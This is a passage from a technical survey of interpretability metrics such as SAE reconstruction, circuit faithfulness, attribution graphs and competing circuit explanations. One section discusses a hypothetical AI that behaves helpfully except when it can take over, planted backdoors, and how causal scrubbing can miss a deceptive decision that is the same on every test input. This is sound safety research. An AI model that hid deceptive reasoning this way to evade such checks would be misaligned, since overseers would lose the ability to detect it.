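Even when nothing cancels, an approximation that does better on average over ordinary text can do worse on a particular task. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2. One SAE in each pair had the usual training objective, and the other had an added penalty for changing what simple linear predictors can read from the activations. Within each pair, reconstruction errors differed by at most about 0.3 percent. On ordinary text, the SAEs with the penalty changed the model's output distribution 1 to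 2.6 percent less. But on prompts like the one about Mary and John, the model chose the right name 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less often with them than with the other SAEs.

### Whether explaining 99.9 percent of the loss would reveal deception

The weakness of averages matters most for models that might behave well during testing and badly elsewhere. One participant in a forum discussion imagined a superintelligent system that acts as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would account for 100 percent of the loss on any ordinary dataset, even though it leaves out the takeover behavior. On this view, the percentage of loss explained would have to reach 100 percent on all possible inputs to rule out such a system, because nobody knows in advance which inputs matter.

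Others replied that this explanation describes only the system's outputs, while interpretability aims to describe the computation that produces them. An account of the internals might include a part that checks whether a takeover is possible, even if the result had always been no. A related approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, raises an alarm when the explanation that covered the model's earlier behavior doesn't fit its behavior on a new input. This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation.

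One respondent argued that researchers would probably understand nearly everything of interest that training had put into a model if they could explain 99.9 percent of its loss on the training data in terms that people understand, and if a test such as causal scrubbing confirmed that the explanation matched the model's internals. In typical accounts of deceptive AI, the system reasons about its situation on a fairly large share of inputs, so an explanation this complete would have to cover that reasoning. The respondent allowed that the danger could still lie in the missing 0.1 percent, or could have come from something other than ordinary training, such as a planted backdoor.

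The first participant accepted much of this and weakened the original claim that the percentage is a bad metric, saying instead that it isn't enough for guarantees. The two sides still disagree about how likely a nearly complete explanation is to leave out the dangerous part.

On an 11-nat scale, the missing 0.1 percent is 0.011 nats per token, enough for a 10-nat failure on one token in about 900. A system's misbehavior could be far rarer than that and still fall within the unexplained part.

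Causal scrubbing can also miss reasoning that takes place on every input. Suppose a model always considers whether to misbehave, and on every test input it decides not to. Replacing that decision with the decision from another input changes nothing, because the two are the same. Researchers could therefore label this part of the model unimportant without lowering their hypothesis's score, however much the model's good behavior depended on the decision. The optimistic argument works best if the deceptive reasoning varies between test inputs in ways that affect the model's predictions. Otherwise, a higher score on the same data wouldn't help, and researchers would need to find inputs on which the decision changes or examine the component directly.

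## How much of a behavior a circuit reproduces

Causal scrubbing tests claims about what each component computes. Most circuit research tests the weaker claim that a particular circuit is enough to carry out a task. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, run the model on the task's prompts, and compare its score with the full model's.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The task score is often a logit difference. A logit is the number a model computes for each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. On the Mary-and-John prompt, the score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A difference of 3 means the right name is about 20 times as probable as the wrong one.

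Researchers also need a baseline, which is the score with every component ablated. The replacement values usually come from corrupted prompts, such as near copies with other names, so this is the corrupted score. Faithfulness is then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}},$$

where the clean score is the full model's. If the three scores are 3.4 for the circuit, 1 for the corrupted model and 4 for the full model, faithfulness is 2.4/3, or 80 percent. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, and it depends on its baseline in the same way.

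*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example in which the baseline depends heavily on the replacement activations. Pythia-2.8B had to name which of three sports an athlete plays. When the activations of all its components were replaced with mean values, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. When they were replaced with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations indicated the other sport.

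Completeness separately requires that the circuit include everything relevant to the task. A faithful circuit can be incomplete if the model has backup components. Suppose the task score is $C \times \max(A, B)$, where each component contributes 1 when it works and 0 after ablation. The circuit of $A$ and $C$ is 100 percent faithful because it scores 1, the same as the full model, but it is incomplete because it omits $B$, which can do the same job as $A$.

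The simplest test of completeness is to ablate the circuit and keep everything else. Here the score drops to 0 because $C$ is gone, so the circuit passes even though it is incomplete. A stricter test is to remove the same part from both the circuit and the full model. Without $A$, the circuit scores 0 but the full model still scores 1, so the circuit must be missing something. But a circuit with 20 components has about a million possible subsets to remove, so researchers can usually try only some of them.

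### Why faithfulness isn't a share of a total

Some components lower the model's score on the task. Suppose the corrupted score is 0, one group of heads adds 6 to the logit difference, and another group subtracts 2. The full model scores 4, so the first group alone has a faithfulness of 150 percent and the second has −50 percent.

This can't happen to the variance shares in functional ANOVA with independent inputs, which are never negative and always sum to 100 percent. Faithfulness is computed from signed scores, and its values for different circuits don't have to sum to any fixed total. In the backup example, $A$ with $C$ and $B$ with $C$ each score 100 percent. Faithfulness can also exceed 100 percent, unlike R squared, which counts overshooting as an error. If a circuit is supposed to reproduce the model, its faithfulness should be 100 percent, and a score of 150 percent is as far off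 as a score of 50 percent.

Faithfulness also depends on whether we average the scores before taking the ratio or average the ratios for each prompt. Suppose two prompts have corrupted scores of 0, clean scores of 1 and 9, and circuit scores of 2 and 7. The average circuit score is 4.5 and the average clean score is 5, which gives a faithfulness of 90 percent. The ratios for the individual prompts are 200 and 78 percent, which average to 139 percent.

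Neither figure describes this circuit well. Errors can cancel in the ratio of averages, as they can in loss recovered. The average of ratios, like the per-token FVU, heavily weights cases with a small denominator. The circuit's score differed from the clean score by 1 on the first prompt and by 2 on the second, so its average error is 1.5, or 30 percent of the average clean score.

### One circuit under different tests

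The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 for prompts like the one about Mary and John. In their original test, the circuit recovered 87 percent of the logit difference when they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's mean output over prompts containing three different names. Their formula doesn't subtract the corrupted score, but this probably matters little here, since a model with no information about the names should have an average logit difference near zero.

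Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole components (nodes) | Substantially higher |
| Use the output on one other prompt instead of a mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
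| Average the ratios instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

Ablating a node changes what it sends to every later component, whereas ablating an edge changes what the node sends to only one of them. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges and token positions, so an edge test at those positions fits their claim best. That test gave a median score well over 100 percent. Some other versions of the test gave scores below zero.

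Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. We would expect such extreme ratios when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit didn't match the model on many individual prompts, even though its average score looked good.

Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different tasks. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so under that ablation the connection isn't part of the circuit. It is part of the circuit when the ablation sets the value to zero, because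 that destroys the information. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the "true" circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

The same choice arises for GPT-2. Under zero ablation, a circuit has to include the decision to output a name at all, while under mean ablation over similar prompts, it only has to account for how the model picks the right name. Miller and colleagues don't recommend one ablation for every purpose, but they do recommend testing edges with edge ablations, respecting the token positions that a circuit specifies, and describing the procedure precisely.

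### What MIB standardized

A benchmark can make scores comparable by fixing these choices in advance. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers four tasks: picking the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt is paired with fixed counterfactual prompts that supply the replacement activations. Faithfulness is calculated with the formula above, using the fully ablated model as the baseline, and final results come from a private test set.

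MIB scores methods for finding circuits rather than individual circuits. A method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against size. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well, including those that outperform the full model. The area between the curve and 100 percent measures how far the circuits' performance is from the model's, whether above or below it. If faithfulness were 120 percent over half the range of sizes and 80 percent over the other half, the first measure would be 1.0, the same as if the circuits matched the model at every size, and the second would be 0.2.

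Circuits that recovered nothing until they included the whole model would have a distance of about 0.75, because the benchmark interpolates between its two largest circuit sizes, 50 and 100 percent. Randomly chosen circuits had distances of 0.68 to 0.75. On the name task, the best method for each of four models had a distance between 0.00 and 0.02. On the harder science questions, the best result for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.18.

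These distances barely reflect how well a method does on circuits small enough to read. Circuits with at most 1 percent of the edges make up 1 percent of the range of circuit sizes, so a method whose circuits reproduced none of the behavior up to that size and all of it beyond would have a distance of only about 0.01.

The benchmark standardizes one task, but other tasks would also be reasonable. Circuits found using counterfactual replacements did better than those found using means or Li and Janson's least-damaging constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also uses counterfactual replacements to evaluate circuits.

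### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Whole attention heads and MLP blocks are large units, and each can do many jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) builds circuits from features instead. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP blocks' outputs instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives what the researchers call a replacement model.

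For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The replacement model built from it had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. This is a fairly hard test, because errors compound across layers and the researchers kept only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

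To study a single prompt, researchers make the replacement model's output match the original model's exactly. They add back each remaining MLP error as a fixed error node and freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each token) at their values from the original run. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes would guarantee it even if the transcoder had no features.

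Once the researchers also freeze the model's normalization factors, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error nodes. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges leading to the output. It is useful to ask how much of the influence on the output passes through readable features and how much comes from error nodes.

### Replacement and completeness scores

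Ameisen and colleagues answer this question with two scores. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and trace influence backward from the output. The replacement score is the fraction of that influence that reaches all the way back to the prompt's tokens instead of ending at an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit. It is the fraction of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. (It doesn't test whether a circuit has left out a backup, so it isn't completeness in the earlier sense.)

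Suppose a path runs from a token through two features to the output, and the two features and the output each get 80 percent of their input from the previous node on the path and 20 percent from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

On one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders that each cover one layer gave a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Longer paths probably explain most of the difference in replacement scores, since they have more places for errors to enter. On another prompt, the average path length was 3.7 with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation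 via probe prompting* reports a similar gap between completeness and replacement, with averages of 0.83 and 0.53 for simplified graphs of two prompts about capital cities.

Unlike faithfulness, both scores always lie between 0 and 1, but taking absolute values hides cancellation. If a node receives +10 and −9 from features and +1 from an error node, its net input is 2, and the error's contribution is half of that. The error's share in the scores is only 5 percent, because the absolute values add up to 20.

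A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it and count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt about an invented acronym, the trade-off between size and completeness was:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A better match to the model's output doesn't always improve these scores. In a joint report from five organizations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's predictions. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the unexplained variance hardly changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. They also found that in many cases too many error nodes remained to trace the important circuits.

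### Checking a graph against the model

Because the match at the output is automatic, the real test of a graph is whether it predicts the effects of changing the model's activations. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and found that the size of the effect on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the directions of the effects agreed fairly well (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the disagreement grew over further layers. The graphs therefore seem more reliable for short chains of effects than for long ones.

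In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in the successful cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. The one-quarter estimate is subjective and counts prompts, so it isn't comparable with a replacement score. But it may be more useful to someone deciding whether to try the method, since a graph can have a high score without giving much insight.

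This can happen when attention patterns are frozen. For example, Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that information about "Sally" moved from the earlier token to the output, but not why the model attended to that token. This omission doesn't lower either score, because both hold the attention pattern fixed.

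*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap. Before normalization, an attention score is a product of two activations, one at the token that receives information and one at the token that may supply it. The researchers wrote each activation as a sum of SAE features, a bias and an error, then multiplied out the product to list the pairs of features that raise or lower the score. In one example, some heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the earlier "Sally" within those heads, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for an aunt.

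Errors can compound quickly in such products. If each side were a single number and features supplied 80 percent of it, only 64 percent of the product would come from pairs of features. The method also explains each token's attention score but doesn't directly explain the final attention pattern, which depends on how the tokens' scores compare. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a related approach and reports how much of the attention score its features leave unexplained.

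### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another way to get readable circuits is to train a model to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

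"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" sets a target score and searches for the smallest circuit that reaches it, rather than fixing a circuit and reporting its score. The target was a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of 86 percent for the right answer. Every node outside the circuit was replaced with its mean over the training data. At equal loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code about as well. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

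The researchers also ran the reverse test, deleting the circuit's few nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact. This severely damaged performance. By this standard the circuits are sufficient and necessary, though the backup example shows that a circuit can pass both tests and still be incomplete.

The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. This test gives nodes outside the circuit values from random inputs, and in early experiments that requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. For example, suppose a circuit favors the right answer by 1, and a node outside it adds either +2 or −2, with a mean of 0. The answer is always right when the node is fixed at its mean, but wrong half the time when the node takes values from random inputs. Causal scrubbing also swaps values that are claimed to have the same meaning, which worked on only some of the tasks.

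The researchers defend mean ablation by arguing that abnormal activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help. Mean ablation also finds parts of the computation that paired prompts can miss. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Swapping made it easier to get good scores, but the circuits it found were less satisfying.

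Pruned models were often badly calibrated, so the researchers fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits before measuring the loss. This makes the target loss easier to reach, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the adjustment is principled in general. Redwood Research did not make this adjustment for its scrubbed bracket classifier.

Perhaps the best evidence for these circuits is a correct prediction about new inputs. In one task, the model has to close a nested list with two brackets instead of one. Its circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times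 as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect the method to explain a frontier model in full.

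## Different explanations with equal scores

The best sum of curves is unique, but many different small circuits or sparse dictionaries can tie for the best score. Suppose we may use only one input to approximate $F = a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance. Using either input alone explains 50 percent of the variance. The average of these two explanations, $(a+b)/2$, would explain 75 percent, but it isn't allowed because it uses both inputs. The best score is therefore exactly 50 percent, and two explanations with no input in common achieve it.

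Infinitely many SAE dictionaries can have the same score. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE can use only one feature, with a positive strength, to reconstruct each activation. The best three features point 120 degrees apart and explain 70.7 percent of the variance. Rotating all three together doesn't change the score, but after a 60-degree rotation, each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest original features.

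Features that always occur together can also lead to different explanations with equal scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. If their strengths also rise and fall together, one combined feature reconstructs their sum as well as two separate ones do. A limit on the number of active features then favors the combined feature, even if the model uses the two separately.

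Nobody knows the best possible score for a real SAE, so researchers can't confirm that two dictionaries both achieve it. They can only compare dictionaries whose scores are close.

### Features that don't recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting weights. An SAE's features have no fixed order, so they paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately with encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

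By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features for an MLP block of Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 percent. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the others. Many unmatched features still had accurate automated descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses features that people could interpret.

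Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between dictionaries to the training loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. Local optima can have different losses, and the paper gives no reconstruction scores for individual seeds, so it doesn't establish that the dictionaries were equally good. Delisle and Tan's five GPT-2 runs are better evidence that different explanations can score equally well, because their scores were almost identical.

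### More data and the recovery theorem

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with relatively little data. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B recovered 99.3 percent of the loss after 5 million activations and 99.5 percent after 500 million. Individual features needed much more data to match those in the reference SAEs.

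| Activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of on each token, while ReLU SAEs use the older penalty on feature strengths. "Same partner" means that a feature's encoder and decoder were matched to the same feature in the reference SAE. "Shared" also requires the encoder and decoder similarities to both exceed 0.7. The gap between the columns shows that most features had a recognizable counterpart long before the two pointed in nearly the same direction.

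The scores in this experiment were close but not equal, and zero ablation makes small differences look smaller. An SAE that recovers 99.3 percent of the loss leaves about 40 percent more unrecovered than one that recovers 99.5 percent. The amount of training may also have differed. According to the paper, every run had the same number of optimization steps and used each selected activation once. But with batches of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, and one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000.

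The runs also seem to have started from the same random weights. Two of the three matched pairs that the paper lists have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise. Runs with different starting weights might match even less well.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when features should match. Take an SAE trained on all the activations and another trained on a fixed random fraction of them. As the number of activations grows, their features converge, apart from their order, under four assumptions:

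1. Both runs have the same training objective, including the same architecture and sparsity rule.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the average loss over the whole population of activations.
3. Training approaches the best solution for its sample.
4. All the best solutions for the population have the same features, apart from their order, with a clear gap between these and any other set.

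Ties violate the fourth assumption, that the best solution is unique. In the circle example, two runs can end up with different features even when the other three assumptions hold and data is unlimited. More data can bring each run closer to a best solution but can't reduce the number of best solutions. Because the theorem assumes the uniqueness that a researcher would want to establish, it is useful mainly as a list of what can go wrong.

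### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Features that change between runs may still lie in the same part of activation space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred. About half of the features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs. Another 8 to 10 percent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 percent. About 8 percent were still unstable when training was extended to 10 billion tokens.

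Removing a random group of stable features reduced explained variance and raised the loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. These effects are averages over random groups, so they are compatible with Delisle and Tan's finding that a model's few top-ranked features can be the least reproducible. Automated descriptions of the unstable features were mostly about spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word.

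The researchers then compared the subspaces spanned by the unstable features in different runs. The directions that best captured the unstable features of one run captured those of other runs almost as well. To show how this can happen, the researchers built artificial activations from 80 ordinary features in 32 dimensions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs found the ordinary features in nearly every run. The features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself matched across runs much better than chance. As in the circle example, the dictionary was free to rotate inside the plane, so different runs could find different features there.

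A stable subspace preserves only part of the explanation. We could still say that the model stores some kind of information in a certain region, but that region is large. The effective dimension of the unstable set was 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. Even a random direction would have roughly 60 percent of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so agreement between runs is less impressive than it would be for a two-dimensional plane. A 450-dimensional subspace is also too large for a person to interpret. People use SAEs because individual features have readable meanings, and the individual features changed between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

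Another remedy is to choose a training method that produces the same features more often across runs. Only 0.3 percent of features were unstable in ReLU SAEs with about 62 active features, but these SAEs explained 83.3 percent of the variance, compared with 89.2 percent for TopK SAEs with 64. The researchers avoided most of this loss by collecting features from many runs, keeping those that recurred most often, and briefly training a new SAE from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as the original.

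A dictionary that recurs across training runs isn't necessarily the one the model uses, because a training rule can pick the same arbitrary solution every time. But checking whether features recur can reveal failures that readable descriptions hide. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, yet the remaining features could still get high scores for their automated descriptions.

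### Thousands of perfect explanations for one small network

Circuits have the same problem, and in very small networks researchers can count exactly how many explanations tie. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. They treat two explanations of the same behavior as incompatible if the explanations describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

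Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first".

The researchers first listed every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then listed every consistent way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, finding an average of 536 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

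Every circuit had perfect accuracy and every match passed all the interventions, so these are exact ties. But the measure was coarse, because a circuit only had to give the right yes-or-no answer, not reproduce the network's numerical output. A stricter measure would probably rule out many of the 85.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of equally scoring circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because less of the network was unused. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation.

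### Mahale's 15,840 analyses

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model. They find one through a series of analysis choices, and other reasonable choices might have led to a different one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how much these choices matter with a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats an analysis under every combination of defensible choices. Mahale was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. This documentation has little value if a second competent analyst would write a conflicting account.

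The study used GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task. All the analysis options came from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Statements from two different analyses disagreed 73.2 percent of the time. The table lists the disagreement that remained when Mahale held each choice constant in turn.

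| Choice | Options | Disagreement when fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for finding circuits | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Some ablations don't use corrupted prompts, so the options make 18,480 combinations. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, so the results cover the other 7,561.

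The circuits had little in common. For the median pair, 4 percent of the edges found in either circuit were in both. The most common statement (41.1 percent) described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5 percent) described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Mahale considers these two statements contradictory, which seems too strong. About two thirds of the circuits behind the first statement have 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the model's edges. The second statement describes much smaller circuits, and a small circuit in the late layers could be part of a large one.

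Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. Between circuits with the same number of edges, disagreement fell to 27.5 percent, or 27.1 percent when the statement left out the size class. But in about 40 percent of these same-size pairs, the circuits have at least 5,000 edges, and circuits that large always got the same statement. Mahale's figures imply that without those pairs, disagreement between same-size circuits would be about 45 percent.

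Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes. Among pairs of equal size, statements about random circuits disagreed more often (42.3 percent) than statements about discovered circuits (27.5 percent), so the discovered circuits carry some information about the model. Their advantage came from circuits of up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits agreed more often, but only because they touched nearly all of the model's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all of them, so every such circuit gets the same statement. This is also why random circuits disagreed less often than discovered ones when all sizes were pooled, at 67.7 percent against 73.2 percent.

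### Whether the circuits had equal scores

The 7,561 analyses all passed a threshold, but their circuits did not have equal scores. Of the analyses that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, 99.7 percent passed, compared with 22 percent of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. More than half of the passing analyses used comprehensiveness, so many of the circuits passed without being tested on whether they could perform the task.

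Some of the circuits apparently couldn't do the task. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 percent and rose with circuit size, and a third of the analyses produced circuits of only 10 edges. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the wrong one, 51 percent is hardly better than guessing. Mahale's result therefore shows how much conclusions vary among defensible analyses, whereas Méloux and colleagues found explanations with exactly equal scores.

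Mahale proposes a criterion for deciding when a statement is reliable enough to file with a regulator. The analyst lists the defensible analyses, publishes the program that writes the statements, and finds the share of analyses that give the most common statement. That share must be at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The actual share was 41.1 percent, too low for tolerances of 5, 10 or 20 percent, which require shares of 95, 90 and 80 percent. The vaguest version, with only two possible statements, reached 72.9 percent, which is also too low for all three.

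With this criterion, a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. But an analyst could pass by listing fewer alternatives or making the statements vaguer. Publishing the list and the statements makes this easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. A statement that all the analyses agree on could also be false, since they could all share the same error.

The 41.1 percent applies to one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026.

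### Equivalent descriptions or conflicting ones

Different circuits might be equivalent descriptions of one computation. A model often has several routes for the same information, and a search that removes unnecessary edges may keep any of them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They used the same search method throughout but varied how common the words were.

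In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted from words of similar frequency. Yet each circuit performed almost equally well on the data used to extract the others, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the models. Adding edges found only in the circuits for one frequency range to the shared core improved accuracy on other ranges 81 to 97 percent as much as it did on that range.

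The tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall memorized pairs after another. In six models, ablations had already confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the tests detected this difference.

Makou and colleagues also report that, in all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the circuits' average accuracies were between 88 and 96 percent, and two circuits with those accuracies and independent errors would agree on 79 to 92 percent of examples.

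Mahale corrected for such chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. The GPT-2 circuits agreed on 60.3 percent of examples, but kappa was only 0.015. Circuits that carried out the same computation should tend to fail on the same prompts, so these were not interchangeable. This doesn't show that they are rival mechanisms, because two circuits too small to perform the task would also agree only about as often as expected by chance.

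Makou and colleagues mainly changed the inputs, while Mahale also changed the ablation and the metric. Miller and colleagues showed that different ablations can test different tasks, so two of Mahale's circuits may each be correct for a different task. The combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8 percent of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size.

To tell whether two explanations are equivalent or in conflict, we need an experiment for which they predict different results. Equal scores on the original task can't show this, and neither can testing each explanation only on the parts of the network it describes. In the XOR network, both algorithms correctly predicted the effects of changing their own neurons. Both may be right, because a network with spare capacity can compute the same answer in two ways. If the network still computed XOR after we disabled the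 neurons assigned to one algorithm, those neurons would be unnecessary, and the network might be using the other algorithm. If it failed, the other algorithm couldn't be a complete explanation by itself.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) give a more general definition, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To test for equivalence, they create variants of a model by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its variants than to those of a second model.

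They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the four algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that count instead. The method compares two models, not two explanations of one model, and it requires knowing which components are outside the circuit. It therefore can't yet determine which of two circuits in the same model is right.

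## How to report the explained share and the remainder

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that when researchers can't tell which of several explanations is right, they should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a comparison against chance.

### Testing methods on random networks

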